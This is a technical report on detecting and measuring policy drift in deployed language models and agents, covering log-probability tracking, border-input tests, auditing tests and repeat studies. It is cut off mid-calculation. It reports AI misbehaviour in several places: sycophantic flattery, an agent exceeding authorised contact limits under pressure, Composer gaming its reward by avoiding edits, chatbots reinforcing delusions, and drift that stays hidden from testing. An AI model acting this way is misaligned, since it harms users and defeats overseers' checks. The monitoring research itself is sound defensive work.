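# Detecting policy drift in deployed AI models, and the limits of correcting it afterwards

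## What policy drift is and when a correction can act on it

Policy drift occurs when a deployed AI model, after its developer has approved it for use, starts to behave in ways the developer does not intend. These models are mostly language models, which generate text, and agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them search files, send emails or run code. Developers test a model before release, but afterwards they retrain it, move it to new hardware, reword its instructions and give it new tools, while users lead it into conversations that no tester tried. Any of this can change the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model flatter its users and endorse their doubts and anger. The damage from such a shift depends largely on how long it lasts before anyone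 notices and whether the remedy arrives before a bad output takes effect.

### The policy and what to compare it with

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, a policy is a rule that takes everything the system has seen and done so far and gives each possible next action a probability. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) writes it as

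π(a | h) = P(A = a | H = h)

where h is the history and a is the action. For a language model the action is mostly text, and the history is the conversation so far, including whatever its tools have returned. Because the rule gives probabilities, the same history can produce different replies, and one odd reply tells an observer little. Drift is a change in the odds.

The survey equates π with the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which is too narrow for a deployed system. The model rarely receives the raw history, because the harness (the software that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and settings) first shortens it, summarises it or adds stored notes. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026), a paper on teaching agents to recover from failures, writes this step as m = f(h), where h is the history and m is the processed version that the agent acts on, together with its newest observation.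 Changing f changes how the system answers even when the weights stay the same, so the policy that users encounter is a property of the whole system.

The intended policy is harder to define. Developers can write it out in a model spec, which Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, describes as a document setting out intended model behaviour, or they can use a baseline, meaning the approved version of the model or a record of its answers. A baseline is convenient because anyone with access to both versions can send them the same prompts and compare the answers. But a model can match its baseline and still breach the specification. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the text-only parts of the company's Model Spec, with another model as grader. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. A successor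 that reproduced every one of GPT-5 Thinking's graded replies would show no drift from that baseline, yet it would breach the specification on 11% of the prompts. Guo and Wolfe caution against relying too heavily on the absolute scores, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or real-world use, but the same problem would arise at any compliance rate below 100%.

In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) broke the OpenAI Model Spec into 405 rules and confirmed five inconsistencies, situations in which no reply can satisfy both of two equally ranked rules. For example, the model should change only the parts of a text that the user asked it to change, but it should also make sure that code meant for use runs. It cannot do both when a user asks it to add comments to broken code and return only the code. OpenAI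 also revises the document, so a model whose behaviour has not changed can stop complying with it.

One sensible approach is to use the baseline to detect a change and the specification to judge whether the change is bad. *SpecEval* (2025) comes close to this by scoring earlier and later models from the same company against that company's own specification. Some researchers use a stand-in reference instead. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far other models' word probabilities moved from those of GPT-4.1, which it treats as a stable anchor and explicitly not as ground truth.

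An agent can have several acceptable paths through a task. If it may check the calendar and the mailbox in either order, neither order counts as drift. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the onset of drift as the step d such that the run matched some acceptable path before d and matches none from d onward.

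### Changes that resemble drift

In classical machine learning, the terms for drift describe changes in the world around a model that predicts a label y from an input x. Policy drift is a change in how the system itself behaves. A shop's customer-service assistant can encounter both kinds.

| What changes | In symbols | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs (covariate drift) | P(x) changes | In December most questions concern late parcels; in June they concerned sizes |
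| The right answer (concept drift) | P(y given x) changes | The shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, and the assistant still answers "30" |
| The system's conduct (policy drift) | π(a given h) departs from the intended π | The period is still 30 days, but after an update the assistant grants 60 to anyone who complains |

Papers define drift terms differently. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses "covariate drift" only for a change in the inputs, such as a different mix of customers at a business. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) uses "concept shift" for a change in the link between input and answer. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in inputs and answers taken together. A reader who sees "concept drift" in a monitoring tool has to check which kind of change it refers to.

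The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. When the return period changes, the old version of the assistant is wrong too, so rollback (returning the service to an earlier version) does not help, and the assistant needs new information. When an update has corrupted the assistant's conduct, rollback may be the right remedy. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) adds the case of an upstream fault that garbles the inputs but does not change the correct answers. Retraining then fits the model to the fault, and an alarm based only on the error rate cannot distinguish the fault from real concept drift.

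Covariate drift can also expose a defect that was there from the start. Suppose the shop approved its assistant after testing it on English questions, and half the customers now write in Portuguese, which the assistant has always handled badly. Customers see a decline even though the function π has not changed. Rollback cannot help, because the baseline has the same weakness.

The right answer can also change within a single conversation. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) studies "intent drift", in which a user withdraws or replaces part of a request. Agents scored worse in these conversations than in matched ones without the changes, sometimes because they put the new value in the wrong slot of a function call. The intended policy of following the user's latest request stays the same throughout.

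An unchanged model's responses to identical prompts also vary. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) calls this noise "baseline behavioural drift", an unfortunate label because the model has not changed. But the paper is right that without measuring this variation, nobody can tell an effect from chance. The usual safeguard is a null test, which compares an unchanged model with itself.

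### Where drift enters

Policy drift most obviously comes from changes to a model's weights. Providers update models under unchanged names, businesses fine-tune them (train them further on their own material), and training pipelines feed a model's filtered outputs back into it, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Training for one task can also change a model's behaviour on very different tasks. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on subtly harmful medical advice, and both shifted towards self-interested choices and compliance with harmful requests. In one of them, the shift did not show when the model reasoned before answering, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. An operator who turns reasoning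 off to save money could therefore expose users to drift that earlier tests had missed.

Serving software, which runs the weights on machines, can change a model's behaviour even when the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces a decline in its Claude models in August and September 2025 to infrastructure bugs. One bug sent requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Another occasionally gave high probability to tokens (the pieces of text a model generates) that should have been rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English questions.

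Prompts and harness settings were to blame in the spring of 2026, when users complained about Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* names three changes:

- a lower default for how long the model reasons, in place from March 4 to April 7;
- a bug, live from March 26 to April 10, that discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had sat idle for an hour;
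- a line in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words, in place from April 16 to April 20.

The bug is a clear example of f changing while the weights stay fixed. None of the three affected the interface that outside developers use to call the model directly, so a test run through that interface would not have detected them.

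Context and memory can cause drift without any update to the model. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which agents write to a shared memory, read back their own altered output, and drift further. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that long coding sessions pulled models away from their usual assistant manner, across 23 models from ten organisations. Compaction, the automatic summarising of a long session, did not reliably reset them. The models were mostly reading a transcript that another model had produced, so the result is better evidence that they are susceptible to drift than of how each would behave in its own sessions. Drift also passes between agents. In the stock-trading simulation in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models kept to their assigned goal under pressure, but often abandoned it when they took over the context of a weaker agent that had already drifted from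 its goal.

Departures of this kind can recur when an agent repeats a task. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) ran agents four times on each task, with limits on what they were allowed to do. Excluding one model that rarely completed its tasks, tasks that produced drift at least once did so in roughly 83–86% of runs, so starting again would seldom have helped.

The people and systems around a model can also push it away from its intended policy. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) put an agent with access to a contact database under sustained pressure to reach more people than its instructions allowed. In all fifteen runs, the agent dropped an authorised limit from at least one database query, and in two runs it also contacted people outside the limit. Doubling the pressure from three messages to six raised the number of runs with unauthorised contact from two to four. Wording the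 agent's purpose vaguely, at the same pressure, raised it to thirteen. On this evidence, the wording of the policy mattered more than the amount of pressure.

### From onset to recovery

An episode of drift has five stages: onset, detection, diagnosis, correction and recovery. The 2025 postmortem gives unusually precise dates for the misrouting bug. The bug began on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. Users complained within days, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and opened an investigation only in late August. On August 29 a routine change in load balancing sent more traffic to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Engineers deployed a fix on September 4. It reached all of the company's own platforms and Google's cloud by September 16,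 six weeks after onset.

The stages can occur in a different order. Sachto (2022) observes in *Are your SLOs realistic?* that, for software in general, rolling back a release often restores service long before anyone has fixed the root cause. Anthropic rolled back a change to Sonnet 4 in response to another of the 2025 bugs, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault in that model. Drift is also not always continuous after onset. El Hamraoui and colleagues point out that an agent may return to its task for a few steps and then leave it again.

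Reliability engineers put a number on such episodes. Brown, in *Know thy enemy*, estimates the yearly loss from a risk as the time to detect it plus the time to repair it, multiplied by how often it strikes and by the share of users affected. For a single episode of drift the same reasoning gives

excess bad responses = traffic per hour × rise in the bad-response rate × hours until correction

A service that handles 100,000 requests an hour produces 800 extra bad responses an hour when its bad-response rate rises from 1% to 1.8%. If the correction takes thirty days, that adds up to 576,000. A rise of 16 percentage points would produce as many in a day and a half. Anthropic's percentages count misrouted requests, many of which still got decent answers, so they are an upper bound on the rise in the bad-response rate. If the rate varies, the total is the sum of each hour's extra bad responses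 until the correction reaches the traffic.

The formula doesn't account for how bad responses are spread across users. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, far more than would be expected from the hourly shares of misrouted messages. The formula also gives a clumsy sentence the same weight as an irreversible bank transfer.

### Offline intervention and online correction

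Corrections differ in when they act. An offline intervention, of which rollback and retraining are the standard examples, uses evidence already collected to change the system between runs, and affects only later requests. An online correction acts during a run, before the deviating output or action takes full effect, such as by holding an email for a check or discarding a draft reply. In the formula, offline intervention reduces the hours, but every bad response produced before it still counts. Online correction reduces the rise in the rate, because the responses it catches never reach anyone.

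Online correction has to judge a single case before the action goes through, whereas an offline intervention can draw on thousands of logged cases. Online correction also needs enough time between the first sign of drift and the action it is meant to prevent. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, every run that put the agent under pressure contained a query that was too broad, and in most of them the agent never sent a forbidden message, so a check on queries would have given an early warning.

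In this report, "online" refers only to the timing of a correction. In machine learning, the word also describes a learner that updates itself from a stream of fresh data, as little as one example at a time. We call this "stream learning" because such a learner may still not correct the output it is producing now.

A patch to the system prompt is an offline intervention with a short delay. OpenAI pushed one late on a Sunday night in April 2025, while the full rollback that began on Monday took around 24 hours. Developers base a patch on evidence from earlier conversations, without checking individual replies before they are sent. It can still look like a correction in mid-run, because if an application sends the current system prompt with every request, a conversation already under way picks up the patch at its next turn.

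Retraining can also be fast enough to make the distinction between offline and online correction less clear. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the makers of the coding tool Cursor collect users' reactions to their Composer model, turn them into rewards, adjust the weights, test the result and release it, all in about five hours. They call this real-time, and it is stream learning of a sort, but it counts as offline because every update depends on users' reactions to outputs they have already received. A correction therefore takes at least some hours. The cycle can also cause drift. Composer at one point learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it was not penalized for code it had not written. The share of responses containing edits fell until the developers noticed the decline in their monitoring and changed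 the reward.

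## Testing whether the served model has changed

Cursor's developers had their own logs and knew when they released each new version of Composer. A business that rents a model through an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another) has neither advantage. It sends requests to a model name and receives text. The provider may keep the same name after fine-tuning the model, compressing it by storing its weights at lower precision (quantization), or replacing it with a cheaper one.

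Requesting a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, does not guarantee that the served model stays the same. OpenAI's older interface attaches a short code, system_fingerprint, to each response. The code is meant to identify the configuration that produced the response, though OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names over two months, sending the same prompt from the same account every time. The name with the fewest different codes, a dated one, returned 37, and the undated GPT-4.1 returned 223. A new code doesn't prove that the answers have changed, since a provider can move requests to another machine with little effect on the text. Because the codes change so often, a customer can't use them to detect an important change and has to examine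 the responses instead.

### Comparing two distributions

Testers usually compare samples of responses. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) test the null hypothesis that P = Q for the chosen prompts, where P is the distribution of responses from a reference and Q is the distribution from the API being tested. If the model's weights are public, the tester can run them to get the reference sample. To look for drift over time, the tester uses the same API's earlier responses as the reference.

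The test produces a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if P and Q were equal. A tester who raises an alarm whenever p is below 0.05 will raise a false alarm in about 5% of tests on an unchanged model. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real change.

Two samples of long answers may not contain a single identical pair, so counting exact matches doesn't work with small samples. Gao and colleagues instead measure the similarity k of two answers by the number of positions at which they have the same token, and compute

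D = (average k within P) + (average k within Q) − 2 × (average k between P and Q)

When P = Q, answers from different samples resemble each other as much as answers from the same sample, so D is close to zero. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models whose text carried a statistical watermark. In the summer of 2024, the team checked 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from those weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model.

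Each of these audits cost less than a dollar, but a customer who wants to learn of a change within hours has to keep repeating the audit.

### Log-probability tracking

Before a model picks a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs will return the logarithms of the highest few, usually between 5 and 20 of them. These log-probabilities reveal much more than the token does, because the token is one draw and the log-probabilities are the odds behind it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on them that works as follows:

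1. Send the prompt "x", ask for one token of output with its log-probabilities, and repeat this N times. Do the same again later.
2. Average each token's log-probability over the N responses, separately for the two periods. If a token is missing from one response's list, use the lowest value in that list, since the true value cannot be higher.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all n tokens. In symbols, S = (1/n) Σ |ā₁ − ā₂|.
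4. Pool the 2N responses, split them at random into two groups of N, and recompute S. After many such splits, the p-value is the share in which S was at least as large as the one observed.

Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in the baseline and −0.56, −1.11 and −3.03 a day later. The absolute differences are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.03, so S is 0.06. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits give an S of at least 0.06, p is 0.004 and the tester concludes that something has changed.

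The random splits are necessary because log-probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed. Willison (2025) quotes research from Thinking Machines Lab that traces most of the variation to server load. Servers process requests in batches, which are larger when more people are using the service. Batch size can affect the order in which numbers are added, and because computers round after each addition, a different order can give a slightly different total. Successive requests may also run on different kinds of hardware. The random choice of a token doesn't cause the variation, since the model computes the probabilities before it chooses. Over two weeks, GPT-4.1's log-probabilities for the prompt "x" fluctuated around steady averages.

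This noise can still cause a false alarm if the tester collects all the baseline responses on a quiet night and all the later ones on a busy afternoon. The test based on random splits may then detect a difference caused by server load, which the tester could mistake for a change in the model.

### How small a change the test can detect

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues created TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it for between 1 and 512 steps, removing some of its weights, or adding random noise to them. Some of the fine-tuning uses LoRA, which takes less computation because it trains only a small set of added weights. The team applied TinyChange to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 variants. They then ran 1,000 tests of each original against itself and 1,000 against each of its variants, with ten responses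 per prompt on each side.

They compared their method with Model Equality Testing and with the simpler approach of tracking a model's accuracy on 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that its test statistic is larger for a changed model than for an unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

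| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices and one response to each prompt every hour, so a full sample of ten takes ten hours to collect. The top two methods have overlapping intervals and differ much more in price than in overall accuracy. The overall scores don't show how widely the methods differ on the smallest changes. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra questions needed about 6% to be removed and Model Equality Testing needed half. TinyChange includes many changes far subtler than quantization, which helps explain why Model Equality Testing scored low here despite its 77.4% power in the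 earlier experiments.

LoRA updates were hard to detect with all three methods. In the smallest model, one step of LoRA moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. Such a small update may or may not matter to users, but a provider could make one without triggering an alarm.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

The low price allowed Chauvin and colleagues to query 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. At the 0.05 level, an hourly test would raise about 440 false alarms a year on a single unchanged endpoint, so the team used a much stricter rule. They compared each set of 24 hourly responses with the 24 before it, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

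This makes the field study much less sensitive than the laboratory results suggest. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, and a single step of fine-tuning would rarely change them that much. The rule could also miss gradual drift, because it compares each day only with the day before.

Even so, the team found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. All but three affected models with public weights, so companies that host such models evidently do alter how they serve them. Models with public weights made up most of the sample, but they also changed more often. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together had three changes in 11.3 endpoint-years of observation, none of them at OpenAI, while the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5.

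The team asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider has confirmed any of the 37 changes, which are statistical findings, but the strict threshold makes it unlikely that many of them are noise.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes another monitoring service, which sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours, converts the responses into vectors and compares them with a baseline. In December 2025 the service raised an alarm about a model hosted by Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The service also followed Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at several hosts.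 In November 2025 it detected no changes at Moonshot's own endpoint, but nearly every check of DeepInfra's version triggered an alarm. Alarms this frequent are of little use for finding when drift began, though they may be a good reason to choose another host.

### Tests that need only text

Log-probability tracking works only where the provider returns log-probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, came close to the same sensitivity using only the first token of each response. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of token selection, to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable token. For most prompts, a small change in the weights won't alter which token that is. But for some prompts, which the paper calls border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and a tiny change is enough to change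 which one the model picks.

A little arithmetic shows why low temperature helps. If two tokens' scores differ by δ, a model at temperature T picks the higher one with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−δ/T))

Suppose an update breaks a perfect tie between two tokens by shifting one score by 0.01. At temperature 1, the favoured token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a tester would need hundreds of thousands of responses to notice. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a handful would be enough. The paper proves more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal available to the best possible test vanishes for prompts with one top token. When two or more tokens are tied for the top, the signal grows without limit for almost any small change. Rounding and noise from server load make exact ties common in practice, although in theory they should be extremely rare.

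The tester searches for border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. For five of these prompts, the tester records 50 responses as a baseline. Each later check needs only three responses per prompt. Three responses to a prompt with evenly tied tokens will all agree a quarter of the time by chance, so agreement on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. All five prompts will show such agreement by chance only about one time in a thousand.

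On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method, a zero-temperature version of Model Equality Testing, needed $67 to reach 0.88. The team found border inputs at 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In an earlier trial, they followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. One matched a public record showing that on January 29 the host Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. The method fails when a provider hides a model's reasoning, because the first token never reaches the customer. Border inputs are also specific to a model, so the tester may have to search for new ones after each change.

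An older method requires no control over temperature and no special prompts, but it needs far more text. For *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They measured features such as length, vocabulary and emotional tone, and compared two collections with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Word count was one of the best features. With 11,000 texts in each collection, testing word count detected a difference in 97% of comparisons when only 3% of one collection came from a successor model. With 22,000 texts in each, it detected a 2% difference in 84% of comparisons. These tests would cost almost nothing for a customer who already stores thousands of comparable outputs, but generating that much text just for a check would be expensive.

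Customers who buy access through a reseller can also use a test from *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It repeatedly asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so the pattern of choices helps identify the model. Five such questions and 250 requests were enough to detect most swaps among 16 recent models. An audit cost less than five cents for the four models whose costs the paper analysed. The tester needs a trusted source of the same model for comparison, usually the developer's own API. The test is therefore good at detecting when a reseller has swapped the model, but it can't detect a change the developer has made to both the resold model and the trusted source.

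### What an alarm leaves open

None of these tests can establish that a model has become worse. Finding out how a change affected behaviour takes tests designed for that purpose. Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with accuracy on a set of programming problems and found only a moderate correlation (R² = 0.392), so a large shift in wording can accompany a small change in accuracy. Dima and colleagues added a line to a model's system prompt that called it "the brightest and happiest LLM ever", preceded by an instruction to ignore that line. The test easily detected the difference, but the average review had, surprisingly, become less positive.

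The cause is just as hard to establish from outside, because only the provider can check its servers for faults. Miao and colleagues found that for some models even a minor change in settings triggered an alarm, although the model was the same. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, saw database code from Claude Sonnet 4 pass all their tests one day and fail one for safe encoding the next. They suspect an unannounced infrastructure change, but with only three to five runs per prompt, the difference could also have been random.

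The absence of an alarm is weak evidence too. A provider could recognise the test prompts and send them to the old model. Providers may also remove the access that tests need. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of 710 reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on that gateway, which makes one-token tests impossible there. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user of OpenAI's GPT-5 series quotes an error message that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. Another user, in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, could get them by switching reasoning off, but a test in that mode may miss changes that appear only when the model reasons.

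Ristea and Mavroudis discuss a stronger guarantee, in which secure hardware signs each response together with a record of the exact configuration that produced it. This would replace statistical inference with proof that the configuration is the same, but the provider has to build it. Doing so at commercial scale takes suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a system for managing the signing keys, which AI services do not yet have.

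Even a perfect guarantee of that kind would not reveal drift that enters through a model's context or memory. An hourly request containing only the letter "x" starts from an empty context each time, so it never recreates the conditions in which such drift occurs.

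## Measuring how far the model's behaviour has moved

To find out whether a change in the served model matters, a tester must choose a behaviour to measure, such as refusing harmful requests or translating accurately. The tester then scores replies from the baseline and current versions on that behaviour and compares the scores. The hard part is telling a real change in behaviour from noise, which comes from the scoring as well as the model.

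### Repeat tests since 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early attempt to measure drift, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, a result repeated in press reports such as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. But all 500 numbers in the test were prime. The blog post *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a further test on 500 composite numbers with no small factors. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so the apparent loss of ability was a change in the default guess. In the revised paper, which mixes primes with randomly chosen composites (many of them easy even numbers), accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The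 size of the measured drift depended heavily on the choice of test numbers.

The scoring rule mattered as much in the paper's coding test. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, the share of correct solutions rose from 52% to 70% between the two versions. The June version was therefore worse for a company that fed the replies straight into other software, but better for a programmer who copied the code by hand.

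The study also included an early null test, which ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice to see how often its answers changed by chance. Answers to opinion-survey questions differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between March and June, the answers changed on 27% of questions, so chance explains only a small part of that change.

Later repeat tests have found changes just as abrupt. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) gave GPT models the same materials science prediction task for 18 months, and a change to one endpoint in November 2024 shifted the results sharply within a day. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues had one model play a user drifting into delusion or conspiracy theories for 20 turns. They graded the chatbot's replies for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion,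 and for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. They then compared their results from early October 2025 with those from a mid-August run of the same 14 opening prompts.

In August, the model behind the API name gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, it showed more helpful than harmful behaviour. ChatGPT-4o scored about the same on both dates, so a difference in test setup is unlikely to explain the reversal. According to OpenAI's documentation, the name points to whichever GPT-5 version ChatGPT currently uses, so customers could expect the model to change, but hardly by this much. The size of the change is only a rough estimate because it is based on fourteen conversations.

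Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the ChatGPT website. Results from API tests may therefore not match what most users encounter, even when the provider presents both versions as the same model.

Averages also hide changes on individual questions. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably changed only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed a significance test. On 300 instruction-following prompts, the average score rose by 1.9 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but results got reliably better on 11.3% of the prompts and reliably worse on 8.3%. These changes almost disappeared when Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels at random, which is another kind of null test.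 The models were released as different versions, but an update under an unchanged name could hide losses in the same way. A business whose requests resemble the 8.3% would get worse results after the upgrade despite the higher average.

### Behavioural shift auditing

All of these studies compared versions once, after collecting their data. Someone who keeps watching a model has a further problem, because each new look at the data is another chance for a false alarm. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a test that the tester can check after every batch and stop at any moment. It works as follows:

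1. Send the same prompt to the baseline and to the current version.
2. Score both replies from 0 to 1 for one property, such as toxicity, with an automatic scorer.
3. Feed both scores to a small neural network, φ, which turns each into a number between −0.5 and 0.5. The network has learned from earlier pairs only, and tends to give higher numbers to scores that are typical of the baseline.
4. Multiply the "wealth" W, which starts at 1, by (1 + φ(baseline score) − φ(current score)) / e^ε.
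5. If W reaches 1/α, stop and report a change. Otherwise, train the network on the new pair as well and continue.

α is the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm, so a tester who chooses 5% stops when W reaches 20. The tolerance ε is the amount of change the test ignores, and it is zero in the strict version.

Each step is in effect a bet that the two versions differ. Suppose the network turns low toxicity scores into +0.1 and high ones into −0.1. A pair in which the baseline's reply scores low and the current version's scores high multiplies the wealth by 1.2. The opposite pair multiplies it by 0.8, and a pair with two similar scores leaves it unchanged. If the model hasn't changed, winning and losing pairs are equally common and the average multiplier is exactly 1. The wealth then tends to shrink, since one win and one loss together multiply it by 0.96. But if drift makes winning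 pairs three times as common as losing ones, the wealth will typically reach 20 after about 37 winning or losing pairs.

The guarantee against false alarms comes from Ville's inequality. A gambler who enters a fair game with one coin, and can't go into debt, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 coins. If the chance were any higher, a gambler who quit on reaching 20 would leave with more than one coin on average, and the game would not be fair. Because this limit covers the whole game, the tester can check the wealth as often as they like. But the limit applies to a single run, so a tester who resets the wealth to 1 every Monday starts a new test each week and could expect up to 2.6 false alarms a year.

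The tolerance makes every bet slightly unfavourable. If the two versions differ by no more than ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1, so the guarantee still holds. With ε at 0.0038, dividing by e^ε for each pair reduces the wealth by nearly a third over 100 pairs, and only a drift large enough to outpace that loss will trigger the alarm.

ε limits the distance between the two sets of scores, defined as the largest average gap that any network of the permitted kind could produce between them. A suitable limit is hard to choose by intuition, so Richter and colleagues measured the distance produced by a harmless change, such as different sampling settings, and used that.

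The toxicity trials used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, with ten versions of each saved as its safety training was removed. With zero tolerance and at most 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the versions closest to the original Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer prompts for versions that had moved further. The false-alarm rate, measured by comparing each original with itself on up to 4,000 prompts, stayed below 5%.

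Fine-tuning Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity raised its average toxicity every time. One group, which included describing code and detecting stereotypes, raised it more than a deliberate attempt to make the model refuse less. With ε set to 0.0038 and up to 4,000 prompts, the test detected the change in all five versions in every run.

In the translation trials, the tolerance was the size of the change produced by adding a few worked examples to the prompt. The test compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, and detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts. Aya's average score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, was 0.297, against 0.168 for Llama. But the test detected no difference between two larger models, with average scores of 0.079 and 0.123, in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. Worked examples had helped the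 larger Llama much more than the smaller one, so the tolerance was about eight times as wide, and a model that scored more than 50% higher still fell within it. A developer who bases the tolerance on an example of acceptable change should check what other changes would fall within it.

The claim that ordinary tests do worse under repeated use has stronger support in theory than in experiments. When Richter and colleagues reran the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after each new batch, it raised false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the three models. The false alarm rate of their own test never exceeded 4.2%. Each model had 24 runs, so the difference is one or two alarms per model.

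The audit also needs a baseline score for every pair, so the tester has to keep the old version running or store plenty of its replies in advance. It will usually miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a rare trigger sets off, because ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger. An alarm shows only that the scores differ by more than the tolerance.

### How many responses a comparison needs

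Developers often want to know something more concrete, such as whether the rate of bad responses has risen from 0.4% to 0.9%. The standard formula for the number of responses to collect from each version is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. With these rates:

- (z₁ + z₂)² = 2.8² = 7.84
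- p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) = 0.003984 + 0.008919 = 0.012903
- (p₂ − p₁)² = 0.005² = 0.000025
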